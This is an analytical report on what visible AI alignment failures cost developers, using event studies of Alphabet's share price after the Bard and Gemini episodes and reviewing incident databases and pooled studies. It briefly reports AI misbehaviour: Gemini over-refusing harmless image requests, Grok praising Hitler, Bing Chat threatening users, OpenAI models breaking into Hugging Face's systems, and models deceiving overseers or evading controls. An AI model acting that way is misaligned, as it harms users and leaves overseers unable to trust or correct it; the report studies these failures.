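# What visible alignment failures cost AI companies in market value, trust and deployment

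## What counts as a visible alignment failure, and how it can cost a developer

AI developers have a fairly definite idea of how their models should behave. They train a model on examples of good answers, write standing instructions for it and publish policies on what customers can expect. Alignment is how closely the model's behavior matches those intentions. Models don't always behave as intended, and a handful of failures have become famous. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Google's Gemini generated racially inaccurate images of historical figures in 2024, and in 2025 Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler. In 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

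Developers have a commercial reason to prevent visible alignment failures if they stand to lose a lot from them. When the losses are small or spread across the whole industry, that incentive is weak, and prevention depends mostly on the law and developers' own principles.

### The definition and its neighbours

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system behaves differently from how its developer intended or publicly said it should. The failure becomes visible when customers, investors, regulators or the press find out about it. The term "AI incident" is broader and covers any event in which an AI system contributed to harm, whatever the reason.

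Other writers measure the departure against different standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a system misaligned if it tends to act against the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a survey of how the largest companies respond to AI risks, adds ethical standards to the list. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions with AI programming assistants, uses only the individual user's instructions and intentions, and counts a failure only if the user objects to it in the conversation.

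When studying what alignment failures cost a developer, it is more useful to define failure by the developer's own intentions than by society's values. Customers and investors commit money partly because of what the company said its product would do, and they can hold it against the company if the product behaves differently. Using society's values as the standard would also make most public disputes about AI count as alignment failures.

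Taken literally, the narrow definition still covers too much, because no developer intends its chatbot to get facts wrong or help a hacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), divides such cases into three kinds. In misuse, a user deliberately instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system "knowingly" causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that the model picked up in training, so a model need not be scheming to count as misaligned. A factual error is a mistake, because the system attempts the intended task and fails. A design choice that critics dislike is a separate case, because the system does what its developer meant it to do and people object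 to that intention.

Four cases show how the definition works:

- In an advertisement in 2023, Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, when, as The Conversation explained, the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had taken them. Google wanted a correct answer and Bard attempted one, so this was an error.
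- Google tuned Gemini to draw a wide range of people and, in the words of its senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan, "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", as reported in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. This was an alignment failure, the result of an over-corrected instruction.
- Grok's antisemitic posts followed from instructions that xAI itself had written. They still count as an alignment failure, since xAI disowned the result, but much of the fault lay with the author of the instructions.
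- A chatbot that spouts abuse after users have tricked it into doing so is a case of misuse, because the bad intent is theirs.

People dispute every one of these borders, including the one between misalignment and error. Shah and colleagues' example of misalignment is a system that gives its overseers confident answers it knows are wrong. From outside, this looks the same as an honest mistake, and the public almost never has the evidence about the model's internals needed to tell them apart.

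The line between an alignment failure and a design choice is just as unclear. Some critics blamed the Gemini images on a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a clumsy attempt made in good faith, according to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*. If the first group is right, Google got roughly what it had asked for and disowned it once it became embarrassing. Raghavan denied this, telling the public, "This wasn't what we intended" (quoted in Gizmodo, 2024). A company in that position has an obvious motive to say so whether or not it is true, which is a reason to check what it said publicly beforehand as well as what it now says it meant.

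There is also no sharp line between misuse and misalignment. If a developer promises that its chatbot will refuse to produce abuse and a user gets round the refusal, the product has not behaved as promised. How hard the user had to work seems a sensible guide. A chatbot that turns abusive after one rude question is closer to an alignment failure than one that needs an elaborate trick.

### What the records count

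Most of the evidence on how these failures hurt developers comes from databases and news reports that don't make these distinctions. The AI Incident Database, which is public, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. The OECD's definition of an incident requires that harm has occurred, and its monitor lists events that could plausibly lead to harm separately, as hazards. The AIAAIC Repository accepts sudden public events that might cause harm. None of the three uses the developer's intent as a criterion. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, comes closer to these distinctions in one clause, which covers a model that deceives its own developer, outside a test, to get around its controls.

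*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions and points out that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes for that reason, but nobody has yet applied any of them to the whole collection. Some entries arguably involve no misbehaving AI. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) points to a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, and a case of industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre.

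News coverage also groups alignment failures with other AI failures. To most headline readers, Bard's error and Gemini's images were both cases of an AI product embarrassing Google. An average loss "per AI incident" therefore includes other kinds of failure, and it could be higher or lower than the average loss from alignment failures alone.

### The channels of cost

A visible failure can reach a developer's finances by six routes:

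- Share price: investors revise what they expect the company to earn, and its market value (share price times number of shares) falls.
- Restricted products: the developer limits, pauses or withdraws the system and forgoes the use it would have had.
- Contracts and funding: customers, governments among them, cancel or never sign, and investors offer less money or harsher terms.
- Research time: staff and computers go to investigation and repair, and the next model comes later.
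- Legal liability: courts award damages, regulators impose fines, and insurers charge more or exclude AI from their cover.
- Trust: users and the wider public believe the company less, which may show up in sales only slowly, if at all.

Adding the six kinds of loss together would count some losses twice. In principle, a share price already reflects investors' guesses about fines, lost customers and delays, so a fall in market value is partly a forecast of the other five.

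For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and documented 68 harmful chatbot conversations in detail. They classed each failure by its most serious consequence for the company. Damage to reputation was the main harm in almost 90% of cases, and legal liability in just over 10%. Financial loss was the main harm in only two cases, one of them Bard's. The company left the product unchanged in 69% of cases, issued a fix in 19%, and shut the system down in 12%.

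That suggests that the typical public failure is mild and that a few bad ones account for much of the damage. But the sample is small and contains only failures that became public. The study also measures harm to deployers, the organisations that put an AI system into use. These include the parcel company DPD and a Chevrolet dealership, neither of which trains models. When a dealer's chatbot misbehaves, newspapers may name the dealer but not the developer. The study also mixes causes. Le Jeune and colleagues trace 76% of the incidents to flaws in the model, 15% to intentional abuse by users and 9% to technical faults, and the first category can cover both errors and alignment failures.

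### Expected cost

A developer deciding how much to spend on prevention has to think about failures that have not happened yet. The cost it can expect is a product of three things:

expected cost = P(failure) × P(it becomes visible, given failure) × loss if visible

As a made-up example, suppose a developer has a 20% chance of a serious alignment failure in a given year, a quarter of such failures become public, and each public failure costs $400 million. The expected cost is 0.2 × 0.25 × $400 million, or $20 million a year. Better safety work that halved the chance of failure would cut that expected cost by $10 million a year.

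Halving the chance that anyone finds out would save just as much, so under this formula concealment is worth as much to the developer as prevention, unless a cover-up makes the eventual loss larger. If a cover-up doubled the loss to $800 million, the saving would disappear. The formula also leaves out the harm the failure does to other people, so a developer that follows it may spend too little on prevention from society's point of view.

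Almost all the available evidence concerns the last of the three factors. A database built from press reports contains only the failures that became public, and nobody knows how many did not. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the official filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them there. Developers also aren't always the first to notice a failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. The analysis covered service faults of all kinds, so the figure can't be applied to alignment failures, but it suggests that developers only partly control whether a failure becomes visible.

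### Absolute cost and relative penalty

How much a failure hurts a company is a separate question from whether failures hurt less cautious companies more than their rivals. A less cautious company can lose a lot from a failure even if its more cautious rivals lose just as much.

The absolute cost is the loss to the firm that failed, in dollars or as a share of its value. The unit matters because a billion-dollar loss would bankrupt most start-ups but is only 0.05% of the value of a company worth $2 trillion. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single misleading AI image in Google Search may be too minor, relative to Alphabet's revenue, for the company to warn investors about it.

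The relative penalty depends on how one company's failure affects its rivals, which economists call a spillover. If a scandal makes customers wary of all chatbots, careful rivals lose business too, and the careless firm may be no worse placed against them than before. If customers switch to rivals instead, the firm falls further behind them. A firm can therefore suffer a large absolute loss with no relative penalty, while even a modest loss can decide who leads the market if rivals gain the business.

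Caution may also fail to lower a developer's expected cost, because a careful developer may have more to lose. A rival with half the first developer's chance of failure might lose twice as much from a public failure, since its customers may have chosen it for its promises of safety. Its expected cost would then be 0.1 × 0.25 × $800 million, or $20 million, the same as the first developer's. A firm known for recklessness has less reputation to lose. Whether real markets work like this is an empirical question, but the example shows why we can learn little about the reward for caution from the size of a loss alone.

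### Why private companies are harder to study

The standard tool for measuring absolute cost is the event study. It compares a share's actual return on the day of some news with the return expected from the market's overall movement, and treats the difference, called the abnormal return, as the effect of the news. The method needs daily share prices, which a private company doesn't have. Its market value is whatever investors agreed to at the last funding round or share sale.

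For OpenAI this leaves a few scattered valuations. The company valued itself at $852 billion in March 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it was seeking at least $1.4 trillion in September and had cut the target to $1.25 trillion by December because investors were less interested than it had hoped. The later two figures are targets, not prices anyone had paid. So much happens to an AI company between valuations that nobody can say how much of a change one failure caused. The company also chooses when to raise money, so it can wait for a scandal to fade.

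A stock market listing helps only gradually in measuring what an incident costs a developer. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. They opened 34% above the offer price but were up only 14% by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Swings of that size would hide the effect of most incidents, and a few weeks of trading are not enough to establish how much the price moves on a normal day. xAI was private when Grok praised Hitler. It has since merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, according to Ruwitch's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026), so investors will hear about any future trouble with Grok alongside news about rockets.

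The gap in the evidence is large. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents, of which 6,771 involve no company registered with the US securities regulator. They link OpenAI, which is unregistered, to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. For unregistered developers, the cost has to be inferred from withdrawn products, lost contracts and delayed research, few of which have a known monetary value.

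## Alphabet's share price after the Bard and Gemini failures

Alphabet, Google's parent company, is the easiest AI developer to study with share prices because its shares trade every day and its AI products have twice failed publicly. The shares fell sharply in February 2023, after Bard's mistake about the telescope, and again in February 2024, after Gemini's images. News reports put each loss at close to $100 billion. The arithmetic behind those figures is reasonably sound, but it is much harder to tell how much of either loss the product's behaviour caused.

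### How an event study works

The expected return in an event study is an estimate of what the share would have done without the news. The usual tool for making it is the market model, which MacKinlay set out in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997), a standard guide to the method:

expected return = a + b × market return

A return is the percentage change in a price, here over one day, and the market return is the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500. The number b, which investors call beta, describes how strongly the share usually moves with the index. A share with a b of 1.15 tends to rise 1.15% when the market rises 1%. The number a is the share's average daily return when the index doesn't move, and is normally close to zero. Researchers estimate both from ordinary trading before the event, often over 120 or 250 days, and leave out the event itself so that the news doesn't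 distort the estimates.

The rest is subtraction and addition:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

cumulative abnormal return = sum of the abnormal returns over the days around the event

Suppose a is zero, b is 1.15, the market falls 1% and the share falls 4%. The expected return is −1.15%, so the abnormal return is −2.85%.

A share price also wobbles every day for no obvious reason, so the last step is to compare the result with that normal variation. If s is the standard deviation of the share's daily abnormal returns in ordinary times, the normal variation over n days is s × √n, provided that one day's wobble does not depend on the last. Then:

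test statistic = cumulative abnormal return ÷ (s × √n)

If the wobbles follow a bell curve, chance alone produces a value beyond about 2 in either direction only one time in twenty.

The measured change in Alphabet's share price depends heavily on the dates chosen. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) defines the event date as the day the market first learns the news, and advises keeping the window around it as short as possible. Each extra day adds more noise and unrelated news.

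MacKinlay demonstrates the method on 600 earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. Across the 238 bad announcements, the shares had an average abnormal return of −0.68% on the day of the announcement. That is nearly seven times its standard error of 0.098%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But these figures imply that the abnormal return on a single share had a standard deviation of about 1.5% on such a day, too large for an effect of 0.68% to be detectable in any one case. MacKinlay warns that "tests with one event observation are not likely to be useful".

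The Bard and Gemini failures each provide only one observation. *Event Studies*, an online textbook chapter, points out that an abnormal return describes how far a price departed from a prediction. Showing that the news caused the departure requires a separate argument, and pooling many cases does not by itself remove that need.

### The Gemini images

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024. Within three weeks, pictures of a black George Washington and of racially diverse soldiers in Hitler's army had gone viral (Hetzner, *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, 2024). Gemini also refused requests for pictures of exclusively white people. On Thursday 22 February, Google stopped the app from generating images of people.

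The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president whose apology the previous section quoted, published a fuller account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that the feature ran on an image model called Imagen 2, which Google had tuned to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people. Google had also wanted users who asked for football players to get people of more than one ethnicity, but it over-corrected when tuning for variety. The model also gradually became far more cautious than Google intended, refusing harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

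Raghavan also wrote that a user who asks Gemini for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one. This is a useful statement of what Google intended, although the company made it only after the embarrassment. He stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Google Search and declined to promise that Gemini would never embarrass the company again.

Elon Musk spent the weekend after the apology attacking Gemini and its product lead on X, and the pollster Nate Silver called Gemini "among the most disastrous product rollouts in the history of Silicon Valley". On Tuesday 27 February, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a leaked letter that the responses were "completely unacceptable".

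On 26 February 2024 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to restore the paused feature within a couple of weeks. Google did not announce its return until the end of August, six months later, and at first only for paying users.

### What Alphabet lost after the pause

The most widely repeated figure comes from Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*, which used Dow Jones data. After the pause, Alphabet's shares fell 5.4%, taking its market value from $1.798 trillion to $1.702 trillion. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, fell 0.6% over the same days.

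The simplest way to adjust for the market is to set a to 0 and b to 1, which means subtracting the index:

−5.4% − (−0.6%) = −4.8%

4.8% × $1.798 trillion ≈ $86 billion

MacKinlay recommends this shortcut only where a proper estimate of a and b is not feasible, because it can introduce a bias. It makes little difference here because the S&P 500 fell only 0.3% that week, so any sensible adjustment for the market is small. Subtracting the index's return gives an abnormal return of −5.1%, or $92 billion. Using the beta of 1.15 from a University of Iowa (2023) report on Alphabet gives −4.7%, or $85 billion.

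Alphabet belongs to both indexes, so its own fall lowered them, and subtracting the index's return hides a little of the loss. A company that makes up 4% of an index and falls 5% lowers the index by 0.2 percentage points on its own. Competitors' shares can have the opposite effect. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) describes how the chip maker Intel's shares fell when it announced delays in July 2020, while those of its rival AMD rose. AMD's rise would have lifted any industry index containing it and made Intel's abnormal return look worse than it was. Similarly, if investors thought that Gemini's trouble would help Microsoft, an index containing Microsoft would exaggerate Alphabet's loss.

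The choice of starting point makes a bigger difference than any of this. Fox Business' 5.4% matches the fall from the close on Thursday 22 February to the close on Wednesday 28 February in MarketBeat's *Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Chart & Stock Price History* (2024). It therefore leaves out the 1.08% rise on Thursday, the day of the pause.

That rise is weak evidence that investors were unconcerned by the news, because technology shares were having an extraordinary week. Hetzner notes that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, had just posted the largest one-day gain in market value in history. Meta, which owns Facebook and sells online advertising as Google does, rose 3.9% on the Thursday, based on prices listed by StatMuse. The table uses Meta's share price as a rough guide to how Alphabet's might have moved without the scandal.

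| Day in February 2024 | Alphabet | Meta | Difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 22 | +1.08% | +3.87% | −2.79% | −2.79% |
| Friday 23 | −0.09% | −0.43% | +0.34% | −2.45% |
| Monday 26 | −4.44% | −0.47% | −3.97% | −6.42% |
| Tuesday 27 | +0.95% | +1.10% | −0.15% | −6.57% |
| Wednesday 28 | −1.80% | −0.62% | −1.18% | −7.75% |

Counted from Friday, the differences between Alphabet's and Meta's returns add up to −5.0%, close to the −4.8% measured against the index. Counted from Thursday, they add up to nearly −8%. Meta is a poor benchmark on its own because its share price also responds to its own news, so I would not convert the larger figure into a dollar loss. It does show that a share can rise on the day of bad news and still underperform its benchmark.

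### Why reports of the Monday loss differ

Most of the fall came on Monday 26 February. Reports of that day's loss range from $70 billion to $90 billion, mostly because the loss was measured at different times. Bloomberg News' *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google's AI offerings*, published while the market was still open, put the loss at more than $70 billion, with the shares down as much as 4.4%. GuruFocus (2024) lists Alphabet's market value as $1,793.7 billion at Friday's close and $1,714.1 billion at Monday's, a loss of just under $80 billion.

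Of these figures, $80 billion is the best for the single-day loss, because daily returns are ordinarily calculated from closing prices. A loss of $90 billion is too large for the change between Friday's and Monday's closes. It could come from measuring from Friday's high of $144.68 to Monday's low of $137.39, which gives $91 billion with the roughly 12.46 billion shares implied by GuruFocus' market values. It could also come from including the following days, as the $96 billion figure does.

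### Whether chance could explain it

MarketBeat's prices also give a rough idea of Alphabet's normal variation. Over the 20 trading days before the pause, the standard deviation of the daily return was 2.11%. A single day accounts for much of that. On 31 January, before the image feature had caused any trouble, the shares fell 7.50%. Without that day the figure is 1.23%. (A full study would use more days and take out the market's movements first, which would probably lower both numbers.)

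Monday's gap of 3.97 points between Alphabet and Meta is 3.2 times the smaller figure and 1.9 times the larger, so the day was clearly unusual by the first measure and marginally unusual by the second.

The four-day loss is weaker evidence of a Gemini effect than its size suggests. Normal variation grows with the square root of the number of days, so over four days it is twice the daily figure. The abnormal return of −4.8% gives a test statistic of −1.95 using the lower estimate of daily variation and −1.14 using the higher one, and neither passes the usual threshold. Alphabet lost more value over the four days than on Monday alone, but the longer period also includes more noise. There is also a selection problem. People looked for the cost of the Gemini scandal because the shares had fallen, and Alphabet moved by more than 4% on three separate days in the three months covered by MarketBeat's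 record.

Options prices suggest that traders were somewhat unsettled, but not panicked. An option is a right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, and it costs more when traders expect larger swings. According to Options Analysis Suite's *GOOG Options History* (2024), the volatility implied by Alphabet's options rose by 13.9% that Monday, its biggest jump of the month. The expected move over the next 30 days reached 7.3%, against a monthly average of 6.6%.

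This method can miss large losses. At a normal variation of 1.23%, a one-day loss has to exceed about 2.4% to stand out, which is $43 billion for a company worth $1.8 trillion. A scandal that cost Alphabet $20 billion would not be detectable in its share price. By August 2026, when Google's finance page put Alphabet's market value at $4.11 trillion, the threshold had risen to $99 billion. The lack of a visible fall after a later failure is therefore weak evidence that the failure cost Alphabet little.

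### Bard's advertisement

The Bard episode a year earlier makes a useful comparison because it was a factual error and not an alignment failure.

Pichai announced Bard on Monday 6 February 2023, in a blog post with a promotional video. In the video, a user asked what discoveries by the James Webb telescope they could explain to a nine-year-old, and Bard gave a wrong answer. *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) reports that Reuters pointed out the mistake on Wednesday, shortly before Google presented more of Bard at an event in Paris. Wednesday is the right date for an event study because there is no sign that investors had noticed the mistake earlier, although it had been public since Monday.

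Alphabet's shares had stood at $107.64 on Tuesday, according to MediaPost's *Google Bard's Public Mistake Worries Investors*. They closed on Wednesday at $99.37, a fall of 7.68%, as Muchoki reported in *Alphabet (GOOGL) Shares Slide 7% as Analysts Disapprove of Google AI Event*. The University of Iowa report counts 12.81 billion shares, so:

12.81 billion × ($107.64 − $99.37) ≈ $106 billion

That matches the $100 billion in the headlines. Bove's own figures, $1.35 trillion before and $1.27 trillion after, differ by only $80 billion because the first dates from the previous week, before the shares rose.

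Other technology shares fell on the same Wednesday, including Amazon's, which dropped 2.0% according to StatMuse's prices. With Amazon as the benchmark, Alphabet's abnormal return was about −5.7%, a loss of $78 billion. Amazon is as crude a benchmark as Meta was for the Gemini week, and the estimate could easily be off by $10 billion or $20 billion.

Alphabet's share price normally varied more then. Options Analysis Suite's *GOOGL Options History* (2023) gives its volatility in January 2023 as 31.7% a year, or 2.0% a day after dividing by the square root of the 252 trading days in a year. An abnormal return of −5.7% is 2.8 times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

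The selling continued on Thursday, and KSL's *How much money did Google lose after new Bard AI chatbot error?* put the two-day loss at $160 billion, which is 11.6% of Tuesday's market value. Subtracting Amazon's 3.8% fall over the same two days leaves an abnormal loss of 7.8%, or about $108 billion. The test statistic stays at about 2.8 in absolute value because the noise also accumulates over two days.

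### What investors were reacting to

Both falls were probably more than chance, at least on their worst days. The next question is whether the AI product's behaviour caused them.

Other events may also have contributed to the fall in Alphabet's shares after Bard's error. Microsoft had launched a rival chatbot in its Bing search engine on the Tuesday, and Google's presentation in Paris on the Wednesday failed to impress analysts. The Inquirer's *Google stocks drop after AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in promo* (2023) blamed the fall on the error, the dull event and the worry that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. KSL said only that the error "likely played a role". Because the launch, the presentation and the news of the error all came within two days, daily prices cannot separate their effects. Johannesson and colleagues suggest looking at prices within the day in such cases. That could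 show whether the shares dropped when Reuters published its story or during Google's presentation, though the two were so close together that even this might not settle it.

The size of the loss is another reason for doubt, because a wrong answer about a telescope would not cost $106 billion in refunds, repairs or lost customers. That is more than a third of Alphabet's 2022 revenue, which the University of Iowa puts at $283 billion. Investors must have been worried about something bigger, most likely the search business. If chatbots were about to replace search engines and Google's was worse than Microsoft's, a large share of Alphabet's future profits was at risk. The advertisement was weak evidence that this might be true.

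Analysts said much the same about Gemini. Bloomberg News reported that on the Monday the shares fell, Ben Reitzes of Melius Research warned in a research note of a perception that Google was "an unreliable source for AI". Reitzes expected people's search habits to change anyway, and thought competitors would gain more if users came to worry about Google's "hallucinations and bias". Raghavan's assurance that Gemini was separate from Search had evidently not removed this concern. Google also faced competitors' successes that month. OpenAI had just shown Sora, which generates video from text, and Hetzner wrote that Google's early lead in AI had "seemingly evaporated".

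Alphabet's shares recovered their losses in March 2024, but Gemini could not generate images of people again until the end of August. This also suggests that the missing feature was not what concerned investors. If it had been, the shares should have stayed down for longer.

The failure may still be to blame even if investors were reacting to competitive weakness, because a company whose AI misbehaves can lose customers' trust and become less competitive as a result. It depends on whether the failure created the weakness or revealed it. Gemini's images may have driven away users who would otherwise have stayed, in which case Google could have avoided the loss by preventing the failure. Or investors may have learned from the images that Google's AI teams were rushed and badly run, which was already true and would have come out some other way.

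I think revelation explains most of the Bard fall and a good part of the Gemini one, though nobody has measured the split. The strongest evidence is how similar the two losses are. An honest mistake in an advertisement cost Alphabet roughly $78 billion after adjustment, and an alignment failure that offended a large part of the American public cost it roughly $86 billion. If investors specifically penalized a product for departing from its developer's intentions, I would expect a larger gap. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft's launch inflated the Bard figure.

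Neither account easily explains the timing of the Gemini fall. The images had spread widely online by Thursday, and in theory prices respond to public news at once, yet Alphabet's worst day was the following Monday. Thursday's rally may have hidden the first reaction, as the comparison with Meta suggests. Or perhaps investors did not care about the images themselves, and began to sell once a weekend of outrage and an analyst's note had linked them to Google's future.

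### How long the losses lasted

Alphabet's shares kept falling after the Gemini pause, from $144.09 that day to a low of $131.40 on 6 March, a drop of 8.8%. They first closed above $144.09 on 18 March, 17 trading days after the pause, at $147.68.

A study would have reported a loss of $158 billion, by GuruFocus' figures, if it stopped measuring on 6 March, but a gain if it stopped on 18 March. Ekkayokkaya et al. want a short window for this reason.

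The shares rose 4.60% on 18 March alone, the day news broke that Apple was in talks to license Gemini for the iPhone. If that news caused the rise, the loss ended with a sign of confidence in the product that had started it. On 26 April, after Alphabet reported strong first-quarter results, the shares rose 10% to $171.95, their best day since 2015, according to Entrepreneur India's *Google's Parent Company, Alphabet, Joins the USD 2 Trillion M-cap Club*. GuruFocus put the one-day gain in market value at $197 billion, about twice what Alphabet had lost in the days after the pause. Pichai attributed the results to search, YouTube and cloud computing.

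Alphabet's shares took longer to recover from the Bard error, before which they had stood at $107.64. According to Options Analysis Suite, they traded between $90.35 and $105.81 in March 2023, reached $108.81 in April, and climbed as high as $125.00 in May. They therefore first regained their old price after about two months, but they ended April slightly below it, and the decisive rise came in May. The busiest day for Alphabet's options that month was 11 May, the day after Google showed new AI features for search at its annual developer conference. The conference is therefore a likely cause of the rise, which fits the idea that the February fall was about search.

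### Why a recovery does not prove an overreaction

The recovery in Alphabet's share price does not by itself show that the market had overreacted, though it may have. Some commentators raised that possibility within days, including Yu in *Did the Market Overreact to Google's Bard AI Presentation?*

A share price responds to all the news about a company, so later good news can hide a lasting loss from a failure. If a failure permanently lowers a company's value by 5% and unrelated good results raise it by 10% a month later, a $100 share falls to $95 and then rises to $104.50. The price is now higher than before the failure, but it would otherwise have reached $110, so the owner is still $5.50 worse off. Alphabet's results in April 2024 could have hidden a lasting loss from Gemini in this way, and so could the general rise in technology shares.

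Neither episode shows that the initial fall was an overreaction, because that would require the price to recover without new information to justify it. The rises that restored Alphabet's value coincided with news, about Apple in one case and probably about AI search in the other. After the Gemini failure, the shares also fell another 3.7% between 28 February and 6 March before they began to recover, whereas a simple panic should have started to fade sooner.

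I find an intermediate explanation the most plausible. Investors in February 2023 and February 2024 may have reasonably guessed, on thin evidence, that Google was falling behind in AI. They changed their minds when later evidence showed that it was doing better than they had feared. In that case, the lower price was a mistake only in hindsight. It still had a cost for Alphabet, but a fairly small one because the company did not need to sell shares during those weeks. Employees paid in shares and investors who sold at the bottom lost more.

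A slow recovery would be just as hard to interpret, since other bad news can keep a share price down after the effect of a scandal has gone. Researchers therefore average over many events, so that unrelated news tends to cancel out, and check whether the average cumulative abnormal return moves back towards zero. In MacKinlay's sample of bad earnings announcements, it was −1.74% the day after the announcement and −1.26% nearly four weeks later. The recovery in the first days was too small to distinguish from noise, so most of the loss appears to reflect a lasting reduction in how investors valued the companies. Testing whether the same holds for AI failures would require enough of them to average.

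## Studies of many AI incidents: share returns and company filings

Several researchers have tried to reduce the noise in a single share price by averaging returns after many AI incidents. Others have searched listed companies' official filings for mentions of the incidents. Share returns measure losses directly, but the pooled samples include few failures by the developers of the most advanced models. Filings cover more of those failures but rarely quantify the losses.

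In MacKinlay's sample, one share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of about 1.5%. If the same holds here, the average over n independent events has a standard error of 1.5% ÷ √n, or 0.14% for 120 events. An average loss of 0.3% over 120 events could then be distinguished from random variation, while the loss from a single event would have to be about 3%.

### AI failures at listed companies

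Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, ran an event study on 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that the failures lowered the companies' market value. Small firms' shares fell more than large firms', and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

These headline findings give only the direction and order of the effects, so they don't provide a loss figure for the expected-cost formula. The effect of company size is partly arithmetic, because the same dollar loss is a smaller percentage of a larger company's value. The listed developers of advanced AI are among the largest companies in the world, so their percentage losses could be tiny even where their dollar losses are not.

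The ranking by type is more surprising. Bard's telescope answer was an accuracy failure, and Gemini's images would probably count as a fairness failure. If the ranking holds generally, investors mind a wrong answer more than a biased one. This may be because customers pay for correct answers, while unfairness often harms people who aren't customers.

But 120 events are not many to divide into four types. With 30 in each, the standard error of the difference between two types would be about 0.4 percentage points, so their average losses would have to differ by nearly 0.8 points to be statistically significant. The types may also differ in other ways. If accuracy failures happened more often at small firms, the ranking would partly reflect company size.

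*The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence* (Chinchankar, 2022), an earlier and much smaller study, found no consistent effect. This undergraduate thesis at the Wharton School examined three news stories about large technology companies. In the first, Amazon had built a hiring algorithm that marked down CVs containing terms associated with women. In the second, Apple Card users complained that the card offered women lower credit limits than men, though New York's financial regulator later found no evidence of discrimination. The third, Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, was a management decision rather than an AI incident.

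Chinchankar's design would have missed most real effects. The thesis averages the returns of ten technology companies after each story, so a 3% fall at Amazon alone would appear as a 0.3% fall. The ten shares did have an average abnormal return of −1.46% over the two days around Gebru's dismissal, which was statistically significant, but they gained 1.23% the next day. The significance test also treated the ten shares as independent evidence. Technology shares tend to rise and fall together, so ten of them on the same day provide much less information than ten unrelated events.

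### Five financial firms

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found the largest published loss, an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04%, in the smallest sample, five American firms. They also found that the losses spread to the rest of the financial industry, which lost 0.13% over three days.

An average loss of 21% is very large compared with Alphabet's abnormal loss of about 8% in the two days after Bard's error. In a sample of five firms, one collapse can produce such an average. If four of the firms had lost 4% each and the fifth had lost 89%, the average would be 21%.

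Ordinary noise is unlikely to explain the 21% fall. Even if the firms' shares normally varied by 4% a day, the average of five independent three-day returns would have a standard error of only about 3%. Something probably went badly wrong at one or more of these firms, but it need not have been the AI incident. Durongkadej and colleagues also report that the affected firms had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower cash flow from operations than firms without AI incidents. They present this as part of the impact, but the causation could run the other way, since investors in an already struggling firm may sell on any bad news. The 21% may accurately describe what happened to five companies, but it is not a credible estimate of what an AI incident would cost the next bank, let alone an AI developer.

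The industry figure, by contrast, is too small to tell from chance. Suppose the industry's abnormal return normally varies by 0.5% a day. Over three days, averaged across five incidents, the standard error would be about 0.4%, three times the reported loss. If the loss were real, it would still matter because it would be large in dollars. An industry worth $5 trillion would lose $6.5 billion, while a firm worth $10 billion that fell by 21% would lose $2.1 billion.

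### A warning from cyberattacks

Economists have used event studies to research cyberattacks for more than two decades. Like AI failures, cyberattacks are sudden, technical and embarrassing, but there are many more of them to average. Researchers had largely agreed that cyberattacks lower a company's share price, until one team tested how much that result depended on how researchers calculated the standard error.

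In *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) narrowed 106,248 news headlines about cybercrime down to 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. They measured returns over three days, centred on the incident. Their main model of expected returns adjusted for the market and for differences in performance between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares. The average cumulative abnormal return was −0.74%, in line with earlier research. They estimated the total loss at $277 billion, or about $1.7 billion per incident. The median loss was only $123 million, so a few very large companies account for most of the total.

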